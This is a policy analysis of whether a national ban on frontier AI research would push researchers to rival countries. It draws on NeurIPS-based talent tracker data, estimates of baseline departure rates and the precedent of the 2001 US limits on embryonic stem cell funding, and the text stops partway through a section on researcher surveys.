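# Would a national ban on AI research send researchers abroad? Evidence from AI and from earlier research restrictions

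## What a research ban is and how it could move researchers abroad

A research restriction is any national rule that limits a line of research, whether by withholding state money, forbidding the work or limiting who may do it. Governments have restricted research on human embryos and nuclear weapons. Some politicians and campaigners now want to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. The strictest restriction is a ban, which is a law that forbids a class of AI research or training inside a country, whoever pays for it.

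A common objection to a national ban on AI research is that researchers can move to countries where it doesn't apply. If the United States banned frontier AI work, an engineer could continue it in a rival country, meaning one with its own frontier AI programme and no ban. China is the usual example. The rival would gain the engineer's labour and some tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but papers don't record, such as how to run a large training job. On this view, the ban would slow AI development in the country that adopted it and speed it up in the rival.

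### The claims inside the objection

The objection bundles together five claims:

1. The ban makes people leave who would otherwise have stayed.
2. They go to a rival country, not to an ally.
3. Once there, they do the work that the ban forbids at home.
4. They have the chips, colleagues and money to do it well.
5. The rival does not adopt a ban of its own.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true, and if one is false, most of the harm disappears. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 100 people leave because of a ban, half of them go to a rival, half of those take up the forbidden work, and half of those find the means to do it well. That leaves about 12 people. This estimate is probably too low, though, because the claims are not independent. Someone who emigrates because of a ban is more likely than the average emigrant to want to do the forbidden work, and will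 look for a place that has the chips. Twelve is also not necessarily a small number in this field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and reports a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

Leaving is also only one possible response to a ban. An AI researcher could change subject, perhaps to drug discovery or robotics, or find funding for permitted work close to the old topic. Some would collaborate with colleagues in countries without the ban, if the law allowed it. Others could afford to retire. Some would stay because they agree with the ban. Researchers were among the tens of thousands of people who signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far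 more capable than humans at every cognitive task. People also have reasons besides work to stay where they are. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* urges governments to treat researchers' "flight risk" as real, but it also cites a 2021 study in which lifestyle, politics and personal relations, as well as professional opportunity, shaped where top researchers wanted to work.

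Research can move abroad even if the researchers stay. An engineer in Seattle who trains a model on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, for an employer in a third country, does not appear in migration statistics. Scher and colleagues draft their rule against assisting forbidden research with this arrangement in mind, and give a similar example in which the company, employee and chips are in three different jurisdictions. A ban on anything a resident does from home would prohibit such work, but a ban that covers only training runs on domestic chips would let it move abroad without anyone emigrating.

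### Five kinds of restriction

Past restrictions differ in what they leave a researcher free to do, and they fall into five kinds:

- Funding limits: the state stops paying for the work but leaves it legal, as with US rules on embryonic stem cells in 2001.
- Domestic prohibitions: the law forbids the work on national territory, whoever pays, as German law does for much embryo research.
- Prohibitions that follow citizens abroad: the state punishes its own people for doing the work in another country.
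- Immigration limits: the state restricts which foreigners may enter or stay to do the work.
- Exit controls: the state stops its own experts from leaving, for instance by withdrawing their passports.

A frontier AI ban would be a domestic prohibition, which matters when comparing it with earlier cases because the five kinds of restriction affect migration differently. Under a funding limit, a scientist who wants to continue can look for private money at home. A domestic prohibition removes that option, so it would probably give researchers a stronger reason to leave. Immigration limits affect foreigners who mostly wanted to stay. Exit controls and prohibitions that follow citizens abroad work against departure, and a legislature could add either to a ban. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would apply abroad, S.321, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in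 January 2025 to prohibit US developers from advancing AI capabilities within China.

The categories also overlap. Many foreign researchers hold visas tied to their jobs, so a ban that closed their laboratory could end their right to remain and act partly as an immigration limit.

### US law and bills in December 2026

No federal law in force bans frontier AI research, so a full US ban is hypothetical. The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Sanders's Senate office called it "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek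 international agreements. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, this definition could cover models that laboratories already run.

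Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted in September that the ban's sponsors had not released the full text and that support was unclear. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) page gives a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. A sentence that long should deter covert work at home, but it would also make emigration the safer choice for anyone determined to continue.

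The bills that have since drawn attention are milder. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to limiting research itself because officials could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

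Another bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, could limit the chips available to researchers who move abroad. It would halt AI data centres in the United States until national safeguards exist (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data…*, it would also put export controls on advanced chips bound for any country without comparable safety laws. If those controls worked, researchers who moved to such a country would have fewer advanced chips to work with.

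Any of these measures might be challenged in court. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* gives two possible grounds: the limits of Congress's power over interstate commerce, and the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information.

### Who makes the argument and who answers it

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay written for an online debate, makes the talent-flight argument most plainly. It assumes a pause in one or more Western countries, with development continuing elsewhere, and predicts a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories in countries without a pause. Researchers who take the dangers seriously would comply while others moved, so even a small outflow could leave the remaining frontier work in less careful hands. The essay adds that, because of remote work, those who joined foreign laboratories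 "wouldn't necessarily need to leave the comfort of their Western home". It also expects governments outside the pause to court AI investment to leap ahead. It is plausible that the less cautious researchers would be the ones to go, but the essay includes this prediction in a list of likely consequences and gives no figures or precedent for it.

AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* makes a related argument, warning that a unilateral halt might erode existing advantages over China. This concern is about competition and would hold even if no researchers moved. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), asks whether, if the United States and China both stopped, the government would need to "revoke the passports of U.S.-based AI researchers" to keep them from joining ventures in other countries. He observes that controls on people and capital are common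 features of autocratic regimes, and asks whether the agreement would therefore have to be global. An agreement with China alone would not resolve the concern, since researchers could move to third countries.

Even supporters of a ban accept much of this. Anthony Aguirre, who favours prohibition, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that people can generally get around a local ban on developing a technology "by changing location". In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour oppose a US ban on new data centres partly because companies could "simply move ASI development abroad" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Yet they also think it "good for countries to ban ASI unilaterally", arguing that an uncontrollable system threatens the country that hosts it. These positions are in some tension, since a company able to relocate its data centres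 could relocate its superintelligence project too. To address this, they propose an international agreement whose terms take effect only once enough countries have joined.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt, make the same argument: "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their draft treaty would have each country forbid the dangerous research within its own jurisdiction. Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics and track where they now work. The treaty's articles on research don't restrict researchers from leaving a country. They rely on penalties and funding, and the funding is modelled on the International Science and Technology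 Center, set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise refers to "steering key researchers towards safer activities".

One passage in the draft's commentary directly addresses the argument that a ban would drive researchers abroad: "Most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". If that is right, a ban would change what most of them work on more than where they live. Both this claim and the brain-drain prediction are assertions about behaviour, and neither side offers evidence for its own.

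The remaining disagreement is over whether a rival would adopt a ban too. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (If Anyone Builds It), from the companion site to a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, answers "Not if they understand the threat." Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, similarly argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, illustrates the reasoning with numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you do better to rush as well. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which the gains from winning may not justify. Both countries racing and both countries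 waiting are then stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, does not claim that the real situation matches this example. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush ahead whatever others do, and without restraint abroad, Carlsmith says, restraint at home "will only go so far". Still, the example is a reason not to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. A national ban might make the rival more likely to adopt a matching ban, by showing that one side is willing to stop.

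Proposing a treaty instead of a national ban doesn't answer how many people a national ban would send abroad, and a treaty would take time. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* starts with laws that countries should pass immediately. Its next phase covers the international institutions that keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. Between the two phases, there could be years in which some countries had a ban and researchers could move to others that did not.

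### Counting departures

The evidence in this debate is often a list of people who left. Leahy and Alfour, for example, write that several employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta's research laboratory have returned to China to join technology companies or found start-ups. That may well be true, but "several" could be a large or tiny share of the people who could have left, so departures should be compared with that total.

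It also needs a baseline, because researchers change countries all the time, for pay, family or a better laboratory. The baseline departure rate is the share who would leave in a year without any new restriction. Departures above it are excess departures, and they are the only ones a restriction can be blamed for:

excess departures = number of researchers × (observed departure rate − baseline departure rate)

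A news report of how many researchers left after a ban doesn't show how many left because of it, unless it also gives the number who leave in an ordinary year. In a hypothetical field of 2,000 researchers, 100 leave in the year after a ban. If 4% leave in an ordinary year, 80 of them would have left anyway and the ban accounts for 20. If 1% leave in an ordinary year, the ban accounts for 80.

Counts of departing researchers need to be compared with the number who would have left anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that ten of 100 top Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 had since left for Chinese employers. Historically, about one in ten Chinese researchers who came to the US for a doctorate has left in the long run, so the count may not show an unusual drain. This comparison is rough because the two groups differ. Baselines are usually rough, since nobody can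 observe what would have happened without the restriction. Analysts have to estimate it from earlier years, which misleads if a rival has raised its salaries since then, or from similar researchers whom the restriction doesn't affect.

Even a careful count of departures misses researchers who never arrive. The Carnegie Endowment sees some signs that the United States is becoming less able to attract Chinese AI talent, although the country keeps most of those already there. A ban could reduce arrivals further. A graduate who stays in Beijing because the job in California no longer exists adds to China's research workforce, just as a researcher who moves there from the United States does.

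## Where leading machine-learning researchers work and how often they move

Most published figures for how many leading AI researchers a country has, and how many leave, come from looking up the careers of people who publish at a leading conference. This method works well for finding out where authors are employed but less well for finding out how often they move, and some of the best-known figures it has produced can be mistaken for counts of migrants.

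### How the talent trackers work

The conference is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the most selective in the field. The think tank MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, used it for a Global AI Talent Tracker covering the 2019 conference, and then for an update, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covering 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's China centre took over the project and published a third edition in September 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

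For each edition, the analysts looked up where researchers with accepted papers had earned their first degrees, gone to graduate school and found work. They treated the country of the first degree as the researcher's origin. Kaiming He, a computer scientist who co-wrote one of the most cited papers of the century, is an example. According to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, wrote the paper at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and now works at MIT and Google DeepMind. Under this method, his origin would be China and his current place of work the United States. His years in Beijing are harder to classify because he was working in China for an American company.

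Origin is only a rough proxy for nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American, and would count as an American emigrant after taking a job in Shanghai.

NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submitted papers in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, and MacroPolo treated its authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. The 2019 sample had 675 people, while the 2025 sample had 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the 2025 data came from OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS receives papers, where researchers enter their own career histories. The analysts traced authors whose history ran from first degree to current employer, using AI tools to process the data and people to check the results. The 2025 sample is large enough to have little random error. Unlike the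 2022 sample, however, it was not drawn at random, and its size does not correct for any differences between researchers who enter a complete history and those who don't.

### The 2019, 2022 and 2025 editions

The table combines the three editions. Where two published figures disagree, it gives both.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
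| Authors of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% or 47% | 57% |
| Authors working in the US | 59% | 46% or 42% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 27% or 28% | 41% |
| Retention rate of Chinese-origin authors | 34% or 37% | 57% or 58% | 69% |

In six years China went from employing about a fifth as many of these authors as the United States to employing more. Its retention rate, the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China, roughly doubled. The US rate is still higher, at 89%, and the 2025 edition puts South Korea's at 77% and Europe's at 60%. China kept an even smaller share before 2019. MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* estimated that about three quarters of the roughly 2,800 China-educated authors from the preceding decade were working abroad, most of them in the United States, with margins of error around 20%.

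The Carnegie Endowment has published two versions of the 2022 employment figures. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, put 42% of that year's authors at US institutions and 28% at Chinese ones, while Carnegie's 2025 edition gives 46% and 27%. The most likely reason for the difference is that analysts can place a researcher either by location or by the employer's headquarters. MacroPolo used both methods in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), its analysis of the 2019 data. It counted researchers at US institutions by headquarters but Chinese-origin researchers by physical location, which put 34% of the Chinese-origin group in China. Sheehan and Zhuang counted by institution and got 37% for the same sample.

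Counting by headquarters would add an engineer at Google DeepMind in London to the US total and remove a Microsoft researcher in Beijing from the Chinese one, which matches the direction of the gap between the editions' 2022 figures. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* noted that most top-tier researchers in Europe outside universities work for American companies, so there are enough such people to matter. Still, this explanation is an inference, and a different treatment of graduate students or missing records could have the same effect. It is safest to compare figures within one edition. The 2025 edition's own numbers show the US share falling by 12 percentage points after 2022, while comparing its 34% with the older edition's 42% gives a fall of only 8.

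In March 2026, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 68% of Chinese-origin authors worked in China, almost exactly Carnegie's figure. It also found that about 37% of all authors worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. Both shares are lower than Carnegie's, but the ratio between them is similar, so the self-reported histories probably haven't distorted the comparison between the two countries much.

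The page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled "Version 3.0", at MacroPolo's old archive address is best avoided as a source. It reports that 72% of China-educated researchers are in the United States and 11% are in China, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's own 2019 figure for the share in China was 34%, and MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work on its site.

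### Figures that look like yearly flows

The 2025 edition reports that for every US-origin researcher working in China, 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment labels this ratio a "balance of talent flows", and some news reports have taken it to mean that 30 researchers move to the United States each year for every one who moves to China. But the ratio counts researchers by where they work, regardless of when they moved, and some of the Chinese-origin researchers arrived in the United States decades ago.

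The ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China is also fragile, because the second group is so small. About 3,500 people in the 2025 sample worked in the United States. If around 40% of them were of Chinese origin, the ratio implies fewer than 50 US-origin researchers in China. The 2022 ratio, 46 to 1, came from a much smaller sample and probably depended on a handful of people, so the apparent change since then may be noise. Given how the trackers define origin, some of these "American" researchers are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then returned home.

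The same edition reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These are not movements during 2025 either, as a little arithmetic shows:

- United States: 34.2% of 10,280 authors worked there (about 3,520) and 13% originated there (about 1,340), a difference of about +2,180.
- China: 40.6% worked there (about 4,170) and 57% originated there (about 5,860), a difference of about −1,690.

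The results match the published figures about as closely as the rounded percentages allow, so the "net gain" is the number of sampled researchers who work in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. It is the cumulative result of many years of migration.

MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if every researcher of Chinese origin lost the right to study or work in the United States, the country would lose 29% of its top-tier AI researchers and China's number would more than double. The calculation assumed that all of them would go back to China, so it shows the most researchers China could gain but doesn't estimate what share would go.

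### A hundred researchers after six years

Following the same people over time is a better way to learn how often they leave. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the 2019 sample, in which 100 of the 675 authors were of Chinese origin and worked or studied at US institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese employers, and three had gone to institutions in other countries. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA.

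If the same fraction left each year, the yearly rates were:

all departures = 1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 2.3%

departures to China = 1 − 0.90^(1/6) ≈ 1.7%

These are the best available estimates of the baseline rate at which leading AI researchers of Chinese origin leave the United States, but they are imprecise because the sample has only 100 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 3.8% a year for all departures and about 0.9% to 3.1% a year for departures to China. The estimates also count anyone who left and came back within the six years as having stayed.

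The years 2019 to 2025 were also unusual. Chinese researchers faced visa delays, investigations and suspicion, which would have pushed the rate up. The pandemic temporarily pushed it down by making travel between the two countries difficult. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had begun to train frontier models, so a researcher could go home without leaving the forefront of the field. It is hard to say what the rate would have been without these factors, but several years of considerable pressure do not seem to have produced a mass return.

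The rate also shouldn't be applied to researchers of other origins, who seldom go to China. The 30 to 1 ratio implies that fewer than one in 25 US-origin authors in the 2025 sample worked there. If Chinese-origin researchers are around 40% of those in the United States and hardly anyone else moves to China, the rate for all US-based researchers is nearer 0.7% a year.

Of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, 34% is about 8,700 people. Roughly 3,500 of them would be of Chinese origin, and at 1.7% a year, about 60 would move to China annually without a ban. Uncertainty in the rate alone gives a range of about 30 to 110. The Financial Times has reported that headhunters relocated about 30 researchers to China in a year. Even if all 30 had left American jobs, that would be within the range expected in an ordinary year. Headhunters handle only some moves, so their count is incomplete, and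 without the same count for earlier years it can't show whether departures are rising.

A few exceptional people can still matter, and the ten who went to China did unusually well. Two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download and run. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese open models.

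Yang's case is the best single piece of evidence for the worry about talent flight, since one departure in a sample of 100 produced a frontier laboratory in a rival country. But Yang left when no ban existed. Someone ambitious enough to found a company in China may well have gone whatever the United States did, and such a departure belongs in the baseline of moves expected without a ban. The 87 who stayed also had strong careers. Forty held professorships at US universities, 41 worked for US companies (more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms), and three had founded start-ups.

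### Fewer arrivals or more departures

Although few people left, China's share of authors rose fast, mostly because far more researchers now train in China and never leave.

Multiplying the trackers' percentages together gives the share of all authors who are of Chinese origin and work in the United States. In 2019, 29% of authors were of Chinese origin and 56% of those were in the United States, so the share was about 16%. It was again 16% or 17% in 2022, based on the Paulson Institute's finding, cited by KrASIA, that 38% of top researchers at US organisations had Chinese degrees. The 2025 edition reports that the 38% had risen by 4 points, which gives about 14% of all authors, though The Economist's sample gives 11%. Over the same period, Chinese-origin researchers working in China rose from about 10% of authors to 39%.

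NeurIPS also accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the trackers' figures imply that the group of Chinese-origin authors in the United States grew about threefold, more slowly than the field, while the group in China grew about fifteenfold. A mass return to China would have shrunk the group in the United States.

More recent data suggest that arrivals have since fallen sharply. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Fortune (2026), the flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States has dropped 89% since 2017, and the decline has sped up, with a figure of 80% for the past year alone. If that means the flow fell by 80% in that year, then for every 100 people who came in 2017, about 55 came the year before last and 11 in the latest year. More people were still entering the country than leaving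 it. Some of the drop could reflect a delay before people who move update their records. Any real decline would barely show in the 2025 NeurIPS data, because most conference authors chose their country years earlier.

The AI Index also says the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country "by far". The apparent conflict with the Carnegie Endowment arises because the Index includes developers, who may never write a paper. Counts of publishing researchers favour China even more than the NeurIPS figures do. 凤凰网, citing the data firm Digital Science, reports 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States.

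Some evidence points to more departures. The Economist found that among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This group differs from the one in which 87 out of 100 stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, many of whom went on to settled careers. The Economist's 2025 group includes recent graduates, who need a first job and can take it in either country, and people who studied outside the United States. Both findings can be right if established researchers mostly stay while more new graduates go home.

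Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which groups nearly 11,000 researchers by the year of their doctorate, suggests that those who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years after graduating. It covers only people with a Chinese affiliation, so it can't show what share return. If the delay is real, some of those who were students in 2019 may not yet have made their final choice, and a follow-up in 2030 could find fewer than 87.

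Whether a ban reduces arrivals or increases departures affects both the size of the loss and who bears it. A fall in arrivals would mostly involve students and new graduates, who have little tacit knowledge from American laboratories because they have never worked in one. An engineer who leaves a frontier laboratory takes much more of that knowledge abroad. The trackers count each as one person, so their figures don't reflect this difference.

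### What DeepSeek's staff can and can't show

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the seven main papers of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose low-cost models surprised American competitors in January 2025. Their June 2026 update found affiliations for 271 of them, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 authors who had held a US affiliation at some point were the most cited group in the study, and most of them are now in China.

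Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem: "American institutions train researchers who leave." Their data can't establish this, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a paper from a Chinese company. People who had returned to China were therefore bound to be common in it, and a Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined Google had almost no chance of being included. The finding that time spent in the United States did not predict return has the same weakness, and it rests on only 13 people who had spent five years or more there.

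The study is much stronger evidence for its other conclusion, that China can now produce frontier researchers who have never trained abroad. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. The talent-flight argument against a ban tends to overlook that the more skilled people a rival already has, the less it gains from each additional one, unless the newcomer knows something that nobody there has worked out.

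### Researchers who stop publishing

A frontier AI ban would mainly affect the staff of a few companies, many of whom publish few papers or none. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 computer scientists to their online career profiles and compared those who moved to six big technology firms with those who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years after the move, the number of papers published by those who joined the firms had fallen by about 57% relative to those who took university jobs, and by about 46% for AI papers alone. They warn that the decline may be overestimated if people publish more than usual just before moving in order to be hired.

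Conference papers help people get these jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. A sample drawn from conference papers therefore includes many researchers shortly before they join a company, but tends to miss them afterwards. The study doesn't measure how many researchers such a sample misses at the laboratories that a ban would affect most, because the six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic and the career data stop in 2023.

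This probably makes the United States look weaker in the trackers than it is. The Economist points out that America's leading researchers increasingly work at secretive laboratories, while Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion and Chinese companies are more open about their models. China's lead of 41% to 34% would disappear if one in six leading researchers in the United States published nothing at NeurIPS and all of those in China published there.

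The same bias could inflate The Economist's figures for the share of Chinese researchers who return home. A Chinese graduate who becomes a professor in Beijing keeps publishing and stays in the data, while a classmate who joins OpenAI may drop out of it. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up largely avoids this problem because they chose their 100 people in 2019 and then looked for each one, whether or not that person had published since.

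It is uncertain whether staff at the frontier laboratories resemble NeurIPS authors. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 35% had a first degree from China. The GPT-5 list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, which lowers the figure. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The share of staff from China could therefore differ a great deal between companies, as could the number of people for whom moving to China would mean going home.

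## The 2001 US limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research

The AI departure rates come from years when the United States had no ban, so they can't show how researchers would respond to one. That evidence has to come from other fields, and stem cell research is among the best documented. In August 2001 the US government refused to pay for much of the research on human embryonic stem cells but left all of it legal under federal law. Scientists and newspapers predicted that many researchers would leave, mainly for Britain. Studies have since tested that prediction with surveys, publication records and data on companies.

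### The funding rule and its timeline

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. A laboratory can keep a population of these cells, called a cell line, dividing for years and share it with other laboratories. Some people oppose the research because deriving a line destroys the embryo. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells, or hESCs, in 1998.

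Thomson relied on money from Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, because federal law ruled out a government grant. Every year since 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey Amendment to the federal health department's budget. The amendment forbids using federal money to create embryos for research or to do research that destroys them. Under the Clinton administration, the department's chief lawyer concluded that stem cells were not themselves embryos, so the government could pay for research on lines that someone else had derived (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012). In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic biomedical research in the country, began to accept applications for such work. It planned to review them on 25 April 2001, but cancelled the meeting days beforehand while the new Bush administration reconsidered the policy.

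On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could fund research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", but not on lines derived later (Bush, 2001, speech reprinted in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put the number of existing lines at more than 60, but five years later the NIH had approved only 21 (Levine, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, 2006). Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments, and some of the lines developed serious abnormalities as they aged.

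The rule did not limit private, state or local funding. A scientist with a wealthy donor could derive and study new lines if the work took place in a separate laboratory from anything with federal funding. Scientists lost the more generous federal funding they had expected, rather than grants they already had. The Clinton administration had invited applications but never paid out, and the first federal money for hESC research reached laboratories in 2002, under Bush.

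Some states funded the research themselves. In November 2004, 59% of California's voters approved Proposition 71, which committed the state to spend $3 billion on stem cell research over ten years. Lawsuits delayed California's first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. New Jersey had already awarded $5 million in December 2005, and Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland also pledged money. Other states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, prevented scientists from deriving new stem cell lines.

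Congress voted to loosen the federal rule in 2006, but Bush vetoed the bill. President Barack Obama signed an order overturning the policy in March 2009 (UCSF, 2009). The Dickey Amendment stayed in force, so researchers still could not use federal money to derive embryonic stem cell lines.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

The best-known scientist to leave was Roger Pedersen, who had worked at UCSF for about three decades and had competed with Thomson to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells. He announced his move to the University of Cambridge in mid-July 2001, more than three weeks before Bush announced the rule, although people often cite him as a scientist the rule drove abroad.

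By Pedersen's own account, reported by Vaughan (2012) for Stanford's medical school, Pedersen followed the British parliamentary debate on embryo research during a short sabbatical in Cambridge in autumn 2000, and offered to help Sir Keith Peters, the head of the university's clinical school. Peters replied, "You could come here." Pedersen thought this was a joke, and was hoping for an NIH grant anyway. According to Manier (2007), in *A refreshing change of climate*, the NIH telephoned on 12 April 2001 to say that it had suspended the application. Pedersen received an offer from Cambridge at almost the same time.

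Pedersen considered the San Francisco laboratory's stem cell funding adequate, but all of it came from a University of California grant that matched a contribution from Geron. He worried that Geron might lose interest, leaving the laboratory with nothing. He compared this to the family sawmill, which closed when its main customer went out of business.

*US fears brain drain to UK* (Times Higher Education, 2001) reported that Pedersen also suspended privately funded work on campus in April 2001. The NIH's rules left it unclear whether a university could host embryo research in a building if federal grants helped cover the building's running costs. The limit on public money had therefore begun to affect privately funded research too.

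The suspended application and the political uncertainty caused Pedersen's move, but the August rule can't have, because it came later. An analyst who estimated excess departures by comparing the years before August 2001 with the years after would count the move in the baseline. An AI ban would probably spend months or years in Congress, and some researchers might leave during that time. A count that started on the day the ban took effect would miss them.

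Pedersen took a pay cut of about 50% to move. Britain's Medical Research Council arranged an accelerated grant under a scheme that offered top foreign researchers up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. It had also helped to bring a stem cell researcher from Harvard to Oxford, and said that several others had approached it. But a year later, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) reported "no stampede". By 2007 Pedersen was trying to hire Americans for Cambridge but getting few, partly because Harvard and the Californian universities were competing for the same people. Manier describes the flow of researchers out of the US as a trickle.

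Still, within a year of Pedersen's arrival in Cambridge, 25 research groups with £30 million in funding between them had joined a new stem cell consortium that Pedersen helped to organise. As with Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI, one person's move had a large effect, but Cambridge was already strong in the field. Pedersen said of the consortium that "Crystals don't form in distilled water," apparently meaning that it depended on this existing strength.

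Pedersen's departure also helped to create a research programme in the United States. Campaigners for Proposition 71 used it as a warning, and Vaughan credits the threat of further losses with helping to drive the measure. The resulting programme later gave other scientists a reason to stay.

Other departures had little to do with policy. Catherine Verfaillie, a leading stem cell researcher at the University of Minnesota, announced in 2005 that she was moving to Europe, at a time when warnings of a brain drain were common. According to *Stem cell researcher heads to Europe* (2005), a news brief for doctors, her reasons were personal. Verfaillie was best known for studying adult stem cells, which the rule didn't restrict.

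### Surveys of job offers and plans to move

Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, ran the main surveys of whether stem cell scientists were thinking of leaving. In September and October 2005 he wrote to 1,033 of them at American universities and non-profit institutes and received 365 usable replies. In January 2006 he put similar questions to biomedical researchers in less controversial fields and received 1,029 usable replies.

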